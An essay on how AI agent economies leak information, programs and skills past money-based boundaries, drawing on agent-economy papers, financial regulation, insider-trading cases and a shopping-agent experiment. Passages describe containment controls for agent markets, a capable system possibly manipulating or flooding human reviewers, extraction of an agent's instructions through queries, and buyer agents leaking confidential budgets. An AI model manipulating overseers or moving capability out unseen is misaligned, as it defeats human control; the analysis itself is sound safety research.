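# Value leaving AI agent economies as information, code and capability rather than money

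## What an AI agent economy is and what can leave it unpaid

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It reads, plans, calls other programs and acts on the results. It usually consists of a language model and an ordinary program that keeps the model running and on task. An AI agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which these agents buy from and sell to one another. For example, an agent booking a holiday might pay another agent to give up a hotel room, or a robot might pay for a summary of where the other robots are.

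Agents can make thousands of such decisions in an instant, far too many for a person to review. Some researchers therefore want to keep agent economies partly separate from the human economy, so that a collapse inside does not spread to businesses outside. Their tools come partly from financial regulation, which covers money and claims on money (rights to be paid, such as deposits, loans or shares). But much of what agents make is neither money nor a claim on it. A test result, a program or a better method for some job can reach outsiders who pay nothing, or who pay an amount that does not reflect what they gained. Either case is an unpaid exit, and a boundary designed to track money may not detect it.

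### Sandboxes and permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls an agent economy a "sandbox economy". In programming, a sandbox is a closed-off space for running untrusted code, so the name emphasizes the boundary between the agents' markets and everything else. Permeability is how much events inside the sandbox can affect the outside, and vice versa.

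Sandboxes also differ in origin. Someone may build one on purpose, for instance to test agents safely, or one may develop unplanned as firms and households adopt agents. An unplanned and fully permeable sandbox means AI agents taking part in the existing economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead there. Permeability results from the choices of everyone who connects an agent to something outside the sandbox, so lowering it takes coordination, and no single firm or government can do it alone. Permeability also depends on how much economic activity runs through the sandbox.

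The main reason to insulate an agent economy is to contain its failures. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites the precedent of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Researchers attribute the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse, to the interaction of such programs. Agents that bargain at similar speeds could cause a similar collapse, and in a permeable sandbox the damage would spread to the wider economy.

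Sealing the sandbox completely would prevent this, but Tomašev and colleagues write that a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless". Agents have to deal with people and businesses that take ordinary money. In one of the paper's scenarios, a network of agents doing science pay each other for access to simulators and data, but their experiments also need materials, energy and sometimes human volunteers from outside the sandbox. The outside world also gains nothing from the work unless someone there learns the results.

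The middle course is a currency that only agents use to trade with each other. Holders could exchange it for ordinary money only under rules and with some human oversight. Suppose a few thousand bargaining agents fall into a loop and bid up the price of computing time a hundredfold within a minute. If they were trading in dollars, the losses would hit dollar accounts immediately. A separate currency would contain the losses until someone tried to cash out or buy in, which the exchange's supervisors could slow or stop.

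In normal times, a firm could use the exchange to buy its agents a computing budget or to turn their earnings into a budget for action in the real world. Tomašev and colleagues want rules that keep such conversions from defeating the currency's purposes, only one of which is insulation. Under one of their schemes, every user starts with the same amount of the currency, so that all the users' agents can bid for shared resources with equal purchasing power. Letting users buy unlimited tokens with dollars would undo that equality. They also draw on community currencies, which some towns and associations issue for local use. One set of design principles for these currencies rules out exchange altogether or, in a looser version, holds it to a low limit. Financial law also has rules for closed currencies.

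The supervisors of an exchange see tokens turn into dollars, but they do not see an agent send a file to an outsider. *Virtual Agent Economies* does deal with information in negotiations, where agents risk exposing their users' preferences, strategies and resources. It proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. A buyer's agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its whole budget. This protects one party to a trade from the other, but neither the proofs nor the separate currency limit what either party may carry across the economy's boundary afterwards.

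### The leakage problem

Three months later, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) returned to the boundary in *Distributional AGI Safety*, this time with a different danger in mind. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear spread across many narrower agents. In their example, one agent directs the work, another gathers market news and company filings, another extracts the figures and another runs code to find trends. Together they produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. Because the ability belongs to the group, tests of single agents could miss it, and the market in which the agents meet becomes a natural place for controls.

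This second proposal goes well beyond a currency in insulating the market, which would also be separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted interfaces, and people would check code, payments and messages before any of these took effect outside. But the market has economic value because it can affect the outside world, and every channel through which it does so is also a possible route for capability to leave. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem and do not claim to have solved it. They warn that a highly capable system might manipulate the human reviewers or send them more than they could read, and they recommend first testing several market designs on narrow, controllable uses.

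They fear a catastrophe in which dangerous abilities escape control and set off a cascade of failures. A company that loses a valuable method to a competitor has a much smaller problem. But both can happen through the same channels, so the proposed controls are relevant to both. Some controls act on transactions, and others on what agents read, send or are able to do.

| Control | Acts mainly on | What it checks or responds to |
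|---|---|---|
| Micro-taxes | Transactions | Each dealing between agents, to discourage floods of them |
| Circuit breakers | Transactions | Jumps in the rate of transactions; also resource hoarding and a surge of new tools |
| Smart contracts (programs that release payment when set conditions hold) | Transactions | Whether the finished task meets the agreed terms |
| Stakes | Transactions | Malicious or negligent conduct, for which an agent forfeits a deposit |
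| Transaction-network analysis | Transactions | Circular trades and signs of price-fixing |
| Gated inputs and outputs | Other outputs | Everything that passes through a defined channel |
| Human checks | Other outputs | Code and messages, as well as payments, before they take effect outside |
| Access controls | Other outputs | Which data and interfaces an agent may use in its registered role |
| Output monitoring | Other outputs | Malicious content, including attempts to extract private data |
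| Information-flow tracking | Other outputs | Where data moves between agents and systems |
| Capability caps | Other outputs | Sudden rises in success on test tasks, or in computing power and the number of new agents |

The division is rough, because a smart contract can bar an agent from opening certain data as well as withhold its pay, and the tamper-proof ledger that Tomašev and colleagues propose would record decisions as well as transactions. One of their proposed taxes applies directly to information. An agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a fee that rises with the overlap between the new text and what the database already holds, so a submission that is 95% redundant would cost a lot and a novel one little. The fee would not apply to information the agent reads there and takes away.

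Both papers consider more than money. Their weak point is that a reviewer at a gate can stop a message only after recognising that it matters, which means judging what it is worth to whoever receives it. Tomašev and colleagues touch on this when they concede that wider use of the database fee would need estimators of the value of information, built separately for each problem, but they do not say how to build them.

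Theft can be hard to distinguish from ordinary business. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a study of how agents hand tasks to one another, lists thefts by both sides of a job. A hired agent can steal the data that its customer supplied for the task. A customer can steal from the agent "under the guise of legitimate work", using a series of queries designed to extract its instructions, its reasoning abilities or the data behind it, and may pay the agent's bills in full while doing so. Customers can monitor an agent's intermediate steps to check that the work is sound, but this may expose the agent owner's trade secrets. The paper suggests zero-knowledge proofs for this problem too, so that customers can verify the work without seeing it.

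### Payments and copies

When an agent pays an outsider 100 dollars, the agent has 100 dollars less and the outsider has 100 dollars more. Financial supervision relies heavily on this fact. The supervisor of an exchange can add up the money that has left, limit how much can leave, compare the sender's books with the receiver's, and sometimes order the money returned.

None of these operations carries over easily to something nonrival, meaning something that many can use at once, so that a copy can leave while the original stays. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time as examples of the ordinary, rival kind of good: one person's use leaves less for others. Any number of firms can use a million labelled images, or the record of 10,000 cars driving 10,000 miles, without using them up. In the simplest version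 of their model, a firm with data D and labour L produces

output = D^η × L,

where η (eta) measures how much data matters. Take η to be 0.1, purely for illustration. A firm that obtains ten times as much data can then produce about 26% more with the same workers, since 10^0.1 is about 1.26. The firm that the data came from still has all of it and can produce as much as before. An auditor who counted that firm's stock would find nothing missing.

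The original holder may still lose, but later and elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms hoard data because they fear that selling it would help rivals displace them. The loss would show up as falling sales, which have many other possible causes. Their model also implies that society can gain a lot when data is widely used. Hoarding limits those gains, so a copy that escapes may hurt its owner and leave the world better off. Whether anyone noticed an unpaid exit therefore doesn't show whether it did harm overall.

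Some nonrival things are harder to keep control of than others. Jones and Tonetti separate ideas, which are instructions for making something, from data, which is everything else that a string of ones and zeros can fully represent. Data can be sent at the press of a button, but its owner can encrypt it, and a very large collection is fairly easy to monitor. Ideas take effort to learn, but they spread when engineers change jobs.

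### Information, software, skills and strategies

A finer division is useful for agent economies because different safeguards apply to each part. Information, in the narrow sense, is a fact that improves somebody's decision. For example, if a team of agents finds that a new battery material fails in the cold, a manufacturer that hears of this can cancel an order without having a copy of the tests.

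Someone with a copy of a program can use it without understanding how it works. For example, agents might write a scheduling program that shortens the time ships wait at a port, and an outsider with a copy could run it at another port.

A skill raises an agent system's capability, which here means its expected success rate on a family of tasks. If an agent files 60 of every 100 customs forms correctly, and better instructions raise that to 85, then anyone who copies the instructions may gain much of that improvement. A skill can leave an agent economy as a skill package, which is a bundle of written instructions, scripts and reference files. It can also leave without a file through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

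A strategy is a plan for dealing with others, so its value depends on what they know. Suppose an agent bidding for computing time always drops out when the price passes twice the morning average. A rival that learns this rule can wait for that point and win cheaply. The first agent still has its rule, but the rule is now worth less, which complicates the claim that copying leaves the original untouched.

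The categories overlap in practice. Skill packages contain software, and a good enough program may reveal the strategy behind it. But an outsider gains something different from each. A fact improves one decision, a program can be used repeatedly, and a skill improves performance on tasks that haven't been set yet.

### What one bit can be worth

Decision theory gives an exact measure of the gain from information. It is the expected payoff of the best choice made after seeing a signal, minus the expected payoff of the best choice made without it. Write u(a, θ) for the payoff from action a when the true state of the world is θ, and s for the signal. Then

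value of information = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, θ) | s ) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ].

The first term averages over the signals that might arrive, with the best action chosen for each. The second uses the single best action chosen without seeing the signal. For a single decision-maker, the difference is never negative, because they can always ignore the signal. The difference is zero when no signal would change the choice.

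Suppose an outsider is considering building a plant around a new chemical process. The plant earns 100 million dollars if the process works and loses 50 million if it does not. The outsider estimates a 0.3 probability that it works. Without further information, the expected value of building is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5 million dollars, so the outsider does not build and gets 0.

Agents inside a sandbox have tested the process and know the answer. One of them sends the outsider a single reliable bit, yes or no. With probability 0.3 the bit is yes, and the outsider builds and earns 100 million. Otherwise the outsider doesn't build and gets 0. The bit raises the outsider's expected payoff from 0 to 30 million, so it is worth 30 million.

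If the stakes were 1,000 times larger, the plant would earn 100 billion or lose 50 billion and the bit would be worth 30 billion, but the message would still be one bit long. A limit on the volume of data leaving the sandbox therefore does not limit the value leaving it. Such a limit can still help prevent the theft of a large program, because the thief has to move all of it, but it is close to useless against leaks of verdicts, prices and test results, which are short.

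If the bit is right only 90% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, the outsider who builds only on a yes can still expect 0.27 × 100 − 0.07 × 50 = 23.5 million, about a fifth less than with a perfectly reliable bit. The recipient's situation affects the bit's value far more. An outsider who already thought the process 90% likely to work would have built anyway, with an expected payoff of 85 million. A perfect answer would raise that to 90 million, so the bit is worth only 5 million to this outsider, and it is worth nothing to someone who can't build a plant.

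A reviewer checking messages that leave an agent economy cannot tell what a message is worth from its contents alone. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) define a measure of information as valid only if it corresponds to the value of news in some decision problem. To apply such a measure, the reviewer would have to know what the recipient was deciding, what the recipient already believed and how much was at stake, all of which outsiders have good reason to keep private.

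### What a payment record can show

Suppose the verdict on the process goes out as one line in a routine market report, for which the outsider pays 200 dollars and from which it gains 30 million. That gap alone does not prove that value left unpaid, because willing buyers generally gain more than they pay. A better yardstick is the arm's-length price, which is what unrelated parties would have agreed to pay for the same transfer. If any competent laboratory could run the test for 200 dollars, that may be a fair price. But if only these agents could have known the answer, and they understood what it was worth, a seller bargaining for itself would have held out for far more, even though the payment record would look the same.

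Existing payment systems for agents keep limited records of what the money bought. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a review of decentralised agent commerce, describes a typical job. A customer's agent locks the fee in escrow, the hired agent submits its work, an evaluator compares the work with the agreed requirements, and the escrow pays out on approval. Even if every component functions correctly, the approval can be weak evidence about the work. None of the 12 systems and standards reviewed fully establishes that accepted work meets its requirements. Seven do so partly or under extra conditions, and five do not do so at all. The five include three payment protocols, AP2, x402 and MPP, which authorise a payment without establishing that the work matches the order.

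Sun and colleagues worry about customers who pay for bad work. Unpaid exits are nearly the reverse, since the customer gets more than the order covered, but the same gap in the records hides them. A protocol that does not establish whether the market report arrived in good order provides no evidence about what else was in it. Better verification would only partly help, because an evaluator who checks the report against its specification will pass one that meets the specification and also contains a verdict on the chemical process. Payment records can still show an investigator who dealt with whom and when, but if the verdict went out in a free message, there would be no payment record.

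The questions to ask about any such case are therefore what left, by what route, what the payment records showed, and what else could have caught it. In the plant example, one bit of information left in a report that passed through an approved channel. The payment records showed 200 dollars for market research. A log of which agents had read the test results might have caught the transfer, as might a reviewer who knew that the customer was about to decide on a plant.

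## How financial law treats closed currencies and inside information

In the plant example, a supervisor watching payments would have seen an ordinary purchase of market research. Whether real financial supervisors have the same blind spot depends on what financial law covers. Rules on closed currencies, which people can spend only inside one game, shop or network, focus closely on money. Rules on inside information are the best counterexample to this focus, because they cover facts, even those nobody paid for.

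### Closed, one-way and two-way currencies

The European Central Bank's *Virtual currency schemes* (2012), an early study of private digital currencies, sorts them by two links to the ordinary economy: whether people can exchange them for real money, and whether people can buy real goods and services with them.

A closed currency has almost no link to the real economy. Players of the online game World of Warcraft, for example, earn its Gold by playing and spend it on equipment in the game. The game's maker forbids them to sell it for real money, although the European Central Bank noted that a black market seemed to exist. Users can buy a one-way currency with real money at a set rate but cannot change it back. Facebook Credits, launched in 2009 for buying virtual goods in Facebook's applications, worked like this. A two-way currency, such as Bitcoin, has both a buying and a selling rate.

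In assessing risks, the ECB looked mostly at two-way currencies. It concluded that virtual currencies could not at that time endanger financial stability, partly because they had so little connection with the real economy. The connections it had in mind were exchanges for money and purchases made with the currency. They would not have included a player learning a programming trick from another player and using it at work. The ECB's follow-up, *Virtual currency schemes* (2015), adopted a new definition that still relied on likeness to money. It defined a virtual currency as a digital representation of value that people can in some circumstances use as an alternative to money.

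### What brings a currency under the rules

In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) applies the rules against money laundering, which require "money transmitters" to register, report and keep records. FinCEN's guidance on virtual currencies (2013) covers only "convertible" ones, which either have an equivalent value in real currency or act as a substitute for it. The duties of a money transmitter generally apply to exchangers, whose business is swapping such a currency for money or other virtual currencies, and to administrators, who issue units and can redeem them. They don't apply to someone who only spends the currency on goods or services.

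FinCEN's 2013 guidance treated people who created coins on their own computers as users if they spent the coins, but as money transmitters if they sold them for dollars. A 2014 ruling relaxed the rule on sales for people who sell coins on their own account, so a money transmitter's duties now fall mainly on businesses that convert or move units for others. The 2013 guidance otherwise still stood in June 2026, supplemented by later guidance, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026).

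Separate American rules on prepaid access cover gift cards and similar balances. The rules are lighter for "closed-loop" balances, which FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Prepaid Access* describes as usable only with a defined merchant or set of locations, such as a retail chain, a college campus or a subway system. The merchants can be unrelated companies that have joined together for the purpose. FinCEN (2016) also classed drivers' toll-road accounts as closed-loop. The rules on prepaid programs do not apply to a closed-loop arrangement that gives access to no more than 2,000 dollars on any day.

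FinCEN limits prepaid access to real currencies, so this exemption could cover a dollar balance that agents can spend only in one marketplace, but not a unit that the marketplace invents. How the rules treat an invented unit depends on whether it is convertible.

The European Union reaches a similar result through what lawyers call the "limited network" exclusion from its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). Conventus Law (2021) pointed out that it contains three separate exclusions. The first covers instruments that can be used only to buy from the issuer or within a limited network of suppliers. The second covers instruments that can be used only to buy a very limited range of goods or services, and the third covers certain instruments with a social or tax purpose that are valid in a single member state. Mondaq gives store cards, fuel cards, public transport cards and meal vouchers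 as examples.

A provider relying on either of the first two exclusions must notify the authorities once payments exceed 1 million euros in 12 months, as the European Banking Authority, or EBA (2022), explains. The notice describes the services and names the exclusion the provider claims. The EBA's *Guidelines on the limited network exclusion under PSD2* (2022), which cover how to judge whether a network is limited, remain in force.

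The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation of 2023 covers credits held on a blockchain if they are transferable, whether or not anyone will redeem them. But its rules on public offers exempt ordinary tokens that the issuer gives away free, and tokens that holders can use only within a limited network of merchants.

### A valuable design in a closed economy

Suppose an operator gives each of 1,000 agents a budget of credits that nobody can buy or redeem. One team of agents designs a plate for cooling computer chips and sells the design to another team for 40,000 credits. An outside manufacturer's agent then asks to see the drawings so it can comment on whether a factory could make the plate. It receives them through an approved channel and pays nothing. The manufacturer uses the plate in its own data centre and saves 6 million dollars a year.

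The credits are a closed currency under the ECB's definition. They have no dollar value and nobody outside the economy accepts them, so they are not convertible under FinCEN's guidance. Nobody has loaded money onto them, so they are not prepaid access either. The operator probably has no financial regulator. If it had one, the records would show a transfer of 40,000 credits between two accounts inside the economy, but not the manufacturer.

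The operator could loosen the currency step by step, and the likely treatment would change as follows.

| Who can buy, spend or redeem the credits | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Agents earn them and spend them only with one another | Closed in the ECB's typology; not convertible under FinCEN's guidance |
| Firms buy them with money but cannot cash out; agents spend them with a few approved suppliers | One-way; probably a limited network in the EU, with a notification above 1 million euros a year |
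| Many unrelated outside suppliers accept them | A working substitute for money; probably too broad for the EU exclusion |
| A dealer buys and sells them for dollars | Two-way; the dealer is a money transmitter in the United States |

With each step, regulators see more of the credits but still none of the drawings. Financial regulation usually applies when people can turn the units back into money or spend them widely, and the manufacturer allowed neither. Insulating an agent economy with a separate, non-redeemable currency therefore involves an awkward trade-off, because it keeps financial losses inside but removes the feature most likely to bring in a financial supervisor.

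### Wording that reaches beyond money

Some financial rules use broader language. In the United States, a money transmitter is someone who accepts and passes on currency, funds or "other value that substitutes for currency", by any means. The design was worth 6 million dollars a year, but it did not substitute for currency, because the manufacturer wanted the drawings to build a plate, not to pay somebody with them.

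Goods can count as "value that substitutes for currency" when people use them to move wealth. Under FinCEN's 2013 guidance, a dealer in electronic claims on precious metals can sell metal to a customer without becoming a money transmitter, but becomes one by transferring value from one customer's metal holding to another customer's account. By the same reasoning, two firms that regularly settled their debts with software licences might attract FinCEN's attention. FinCEN used the phrase again in its 2019 guidance on sales of new digital tokens. According to JD Supra's summary, money transmission connected with such fundraising is generally exempt unless the issuer meant the token to serve as value that substitutes for currency.

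Sanctions law goes further. The EU's main regulation on Russian asset freezes, Regulation 269/2014, bars people from making "economic resources" available to anyone on its list. The term covers any asset, tangible or intangible, that is not funds but can be used to obtain funds, goods or services. If the manufacturer in the example were on the list, giving it the drawings for free could still break the law.

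Financial rules can cover unpaid transfers of things other than money, as sanctions rules do. The sanctions rule is workable because it depends on who receives the asset, so a compliance officer can check the recipient's name against a list without estimating what the asset is worth. The rule does not cover transfers to recipients who are not on any list, however much value leaves.

### Inside information

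Insider-trading law restricts how people use and share certain information. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, information is inside information if it is precise, not yet public, directly or indirectly about a company or its securities, and likely to significantly affect the price of those securities if it became public. American law has no single statutory definition. Its courts ask whether the information was non-public and "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor, and whether the person who traded on it or passed it on broke a duty of trust.

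The European rules also forbid insiders to disclose such information outside the normal course of their work, even if nobody trades on it. An engineer who tells a friend over dinner that a drug trial has failed may commit an offence although no money moves. This is an exception to the idea that financial rules only follow money and claims, but it is limited to information linked to securities markets. The test result in the plant example could well be inside information if a listed company owns the chemical process. The same result can be worth just as much to an outsider but fall outside the definition if the owner is a private laboratory and no traded price depends on it.

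A bank's lending department may learn that a borrower is about to miss a payment while the bank's traders are dealing in that borrower's shares. Banks use information barriers to keep such inside information from the traders. Lenders and traders work in separate teams and offices, on separate computer systems, and compliance staff approve any contact between them. Banks also keep restricted lists of companies whose securities their staff may not trade.

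A second tool is the insider list. The Market Abuse Regulation requires companies and their advisers to record who has access to inside information, why they have it, and when they obtained it. An agent economy could keep such a list more easily than a bank can, because software can log every file that an agent opens. The list would still record only access. If an agent read a test result and later worked the answer into a market report, the log would identify the agent as a possible source of the leak, but not the sentence that revealed the answer.

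Exchanges and brokers also use surveillance software to look for unusual trades shortly before an announcement, and EU rules require firms to report suspicious ones. Investigators then compare the traders' names with insider lists, phone records and family connections. An investigation therefore usually starts with a trade and works back to the leak. Tips from colleagues can start one too, but if nobody trades on the information or reports the leak, investigators seldom have a reason to check the insider list.

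### How much leaked information escapes detection

Credit default swaps provide evidence that information barriers leak. These contracts pay out if a borrower defaults, so their price rises when default looks more likely. Some of the traders are banks that also lend to the borrower, so they may know about trouble before shareholders do.

Viral Acharya and Timothy Johnson, in *Insider Trading in Credit Derivatives* (2007), studied 79 companies between 2001 and 2004. They first removed from each day's change in the swap price whatever current and past share returns could explain. The remainder, u, is news that had reached the swap market but not the stock market. They then tested whether it predicted later share returns. In simplified form,

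share return on day t = a + Σₖ (bₖ + cₖ × D) × u on day t−k + other terms,

where D is 1 for companies that suffered a serious credit deterioration and 0 for the rest. If both markets learned everything at the same time, b and c would be zero.

The swap market had no such lead for most companies, but it did for those that ran into credit trouble, and only for bad news, which lenders would learn first. The lead was larger for companies with more banking relationships, where more people were in a position to leak. Acharya and Johnson read the pattern as consistent with insider trading, though prices alone cannot show who traded on what information. They found no sign that the leaks had harmed liquidity or prices in either market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission did not bring its first insider-trading case over credit default swaps until 2009, and it lost the case in 2010.

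Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš, in *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?*, tried to estimate the total, including cases that nobody discovered. The difficulty is that prosecutions reveal only a product of two unknowns:

share of events prosecuted = share with insider trading × chance that a case leads to prosecution.

If prosecutors bring cases over 4% of takeovers, for instance, insiders may have traded in 4% of them and always been caught, or traded in 20% and been caught one time in five. Patel and Putniņš jointly estimated how often insiders trade and how often they are caught, using factors that should affect one but not the other. They concluded that insider trading occurs in about one in five takeovers and one in 20 quarterly earnings announcements, at least four times as often as it is prosecuted.

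The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumptions that separate the two parts, and nobody can check it against a true count. Still, it suggests that most insider trading goes unpunished even in stock markets, after decades of surveillance. Both studies also omit leaks that never led to a trade, and those leaks matter most for a payment-based boundary.

### Bets on company secrets

Prediction markets have recently made it possible to trade on more kinds of secrets. They sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens, such as a company releasing a product by a certain date. News of a release date might barely move a large company's share price, and a private company has no publicly traded shares. But a contract on the date can go from almost nothing to full value in a day.

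In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee who, according to an internal message, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of the report. OpenAI confirmed the case but did not name the employee or describe the trades, so it is unclear whether the betting records or something inside the company exposed the employee.

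The same report contains weaker evidence that the problem is wider. Polymarket, one of the largest of these sites, records its bets on a public blockchain under pseudonyms. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, searched the record back to March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider bets on OpenAI events. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts with no trading history bet $309,486 in total on the correct outcome. Such a cluster can justify an investigation, but it cannot prove that any of the account holders had inside information.

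The charges against Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo, which concern search data rather than AI, describe each step of turning secret information into money. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he looked up confidential figures in an internal tool, risked about $2.75 million on related Polymarket contracts in late 2025, and made about $1.2 million. One bet, placed when market prices implied almost no chance of success, was that the singer D4vd would be the year's most-searched person, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). Google said the tool was open to all its employees. In September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was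 Just Gambling* (2026).

If the allegations are true, the information that left Google was a handful of names and rankings in an employee's head. Google's access controls did not stop the leak, but it showed up in payment records as large, improbable bets that proved accurate, placed shortly before an announcement. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Polymarket says it flagged the trader to the authorities, and that the site sometimes lets customers register without identity checks. Prosecutors also charged Spagnuolo with money laundering, alleging attempts to hide the source of the winnings. Financial rules caught this alleged leak because the alleged leaker used the information to make money.

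Arrests seem few compared with the number of suspicious accounts. By Polymarket's count, Spagnuolo's arrest in May 2026 brought the industry's total to two. The other was of a soldier accused of betting on a raid in Venezuela that the soldier had helped to plan. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 long-shot bets on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious accounts in military markets alone. These figures do not give a detection rate, because a suspicious account may not have traded on inside information and one person can hold several accounts.

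The Collective also points out that if speculators can spot insider bets as they happen, foreign militaries and intelligence agencies can too. A bet that helps investigators identify a leaker may also reveal the secret to anyone watching the price.

### Whether every leak must eventually become money

These cases support a serious defence of monetary perimeters. Its premise is that leaked information is worth something only if somebody uses it, and that the use eventually brings in money through a winning bet, a higher share price or better sales. If so, regulators can monitor the points where value turns into money instead of watching every message. At those points they already have records, identity checks and the power to take profits away.

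The argument works well for a quick trade on a dated event. The information loses its value once the announcement is public, so the leaker has to act beforehand, and the gain arrives in one identifiable account. Investigators can compare the time of the trade with the time of access. Taking the profit also removes most of what the leak was worth to the trader, who can't use the same information for another bet after the announcement. In August 2026 a former White House teleprompter operator settled a prediction-market case with the US commodities regulator, agreeing to hand over more than 100,000 dollars in profits, pay a 65,000-dollar fine and accept a three-year trading ban, as Fortune's *Former White House teleprompter operator must turn over more than $100,000* (2026) reported.

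The manufacturer with the cooling plate, by contrast, gains a lower electricity bill. If the bill falls from 200 million dollars a year to 194 million, a mild summer or a cheaper supply contract could also explain the 3% drop. An auditor could see the saving in the accounts, and a tax on profits would collect a share of it, but nothing in the accounts connects it with drawings that arrived two years earlier. Even if the manufacturer were fined, it would still have the design.

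Sometimes a tip is valuable because it prevents a payment. If the outsider expected the chemical process to work and would have built the plant anyway, a tip that the process fails saves them a large loss. They then build nothing, so no bank has a transaction to examine. Securities law has the same gap. If an investor is about to buy shares, hears bad news from an insider and places no order, there is no trade to prosecute. The European rules do cover someone who cancels or changes an existing order because of inside information, but in that case the order leaves a record.

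Inside information is even harder to trace when it is used in an AI model. Suppose a developer obtains a leaked method for checking contracts, trains a model with it, and raises the model's success rate on that work from 80% to 84%. Subscribers keep paying the same monthly fee. Any extra revenue comes from customers who might otherwise have left, and it is mixed with the effects of every other improvement to the product. The developer's payment records could be complete and accurate yet contain no entry that an investigator could match to the leak.

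Surveillance may also push leaks towards these slower uses. Someone who knows that regulators watch for well-timed trades has a reason to take a secret to a company that can use it quietly, perhaps in return for a job a year later, which would be hard to trace to the leak.

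## Shopping and bargaining agents that reveal what their users would pay

Every leak described so far involved a secret that somebody passed on or traded on, such as a test result or a release date. A shopping agent can reveal its user's willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still buy, just by shopping the way the user would. A seller who knows that limit can raise the price up to it without losing the sale.

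### An experiment with headphones

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested how much a seller could learn about a buyer's willingness to pay from a conversation. A buyer's agent shopped for wireless headphones in a conversation of up to four turns with a seller's agent, which had five models in stock at prices from $49.99 to $399.99. A third agent then read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would have paid. It did not have the price list, but it saw any prices mentioned in the conversation.

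Half of the buyers' agents received a dollar budget and strict instructions to keep it confidential. The other half instead received a short description of a customer, such as a graduate student with very little money or an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on a home listening setup. Alavi and Nozari gave each of the six descriptions a target between $50 and $500, which the agents never saw, and used the same six amounts as the confidential budgets. They ran 60 conversations for each of the 12 combinations, 720 in all.

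| Target | Average estimate, customer description | Same conversations, identity cues removed | Average estimate, confidential budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $222 |

Alavi and Nozari summarise each column by fitting a straight line,

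average estimate = a + b × target,

where b is the slope. A slope of 1 means that the estimate rises by a dollar for every extra dollar the buyer would pay. A slope of 0 means that the estimator makes the same guess for everyone. With customer descriptions the slope was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.05. With confidential budgets it was 0.21 (0.17 to 0.26), so two buyers whose budgets differed by $100 got estimates only about $21 apart.

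Even with a slope of 1, the estimates for described customers were about $34 too high on average. Individual guesses for these customers missed by an average of $48, compared with $92 for confidential budgets, and only 58% fell within 25% of the target. With some experience, a seller could correct for a constant overestimate, but not for the scatter in individual guesses.

The estimator also needed the quoted prices to get the scale right. When Alavi and Nozari deleted all dollar amounts from the transcripts, the estimator still ranked the six customers correctly, but it put the audiophile's limit at $1,390 and the slope rose to 2.90. A real seller knows its own prices, so needing them would hardly hinder it.

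### Why keeping quiet may not be enough

Alavi and Nozari tested whether the estimator was just reading that the buyer was a student and guessing that students are poor. They had another agent remove every mention of the customer's job, possessions, hobbies and finances from the transcripts, while keeping the questions, comparisons and reactions to prices. The slope was still 0.93. The student's agent weighed at length whether a better pair was worth another $40. The audiophile's agent asked about technical details such as driver impedance and did not object to a price of $399.99. A few plain hints survived the editing, since some conversations still open with a request for something reasonably priced, but such remarks are also part of how people shop.

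A separate test removed every word about money from the descriptions themselves. The slope fell to 0.85, and the average estimate for the $50 student rose to $142, because the agent no longer resisted the mid-priced models. Some of the signal therefore comes from what users tell their agents about money, but most of it remains without those details.

Alavi and Nozari call the cause "role coherence", meaning that the agent acts consistently with the character it represents. They conclude that telling the agent to keep quiet cannot prevent the leak. An instruction can forbid a number or a phrase, but the information is spread across everything the agent asks about, compares and hesitates over. The agent makes those choices to shop for the user, so an agent that shops better also reveals more.

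The experiment does not fully support the conclusion, because no agent received both a customer description and an instruction to shop like an average customer. The low slope for confidential budgets is also hard to interpret. Those agents had no customer to imitate, so the slope could reflect the instruction, the missing description or both.

A more serious problem is that the researchers invented the target spending levels rather than asking real consultants or students what they would pay. The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also played the buyer, the seller, the estimator and the editor. The experiment shows that one copy of a model can recover the spending level researchers attached to a description from how another copy acts it out. The two copies may share stereotypes that real customers don't fit. Even among the invented customers, three different descriptions of a $300 buyer produced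 average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

### What the seller gains

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $300 for headphones that a shop sells to everyone for $200. The buyer pays $100 less than their limit. If the shop infers the limit and quotes this buyer $300 instead, the shop gets that $100.

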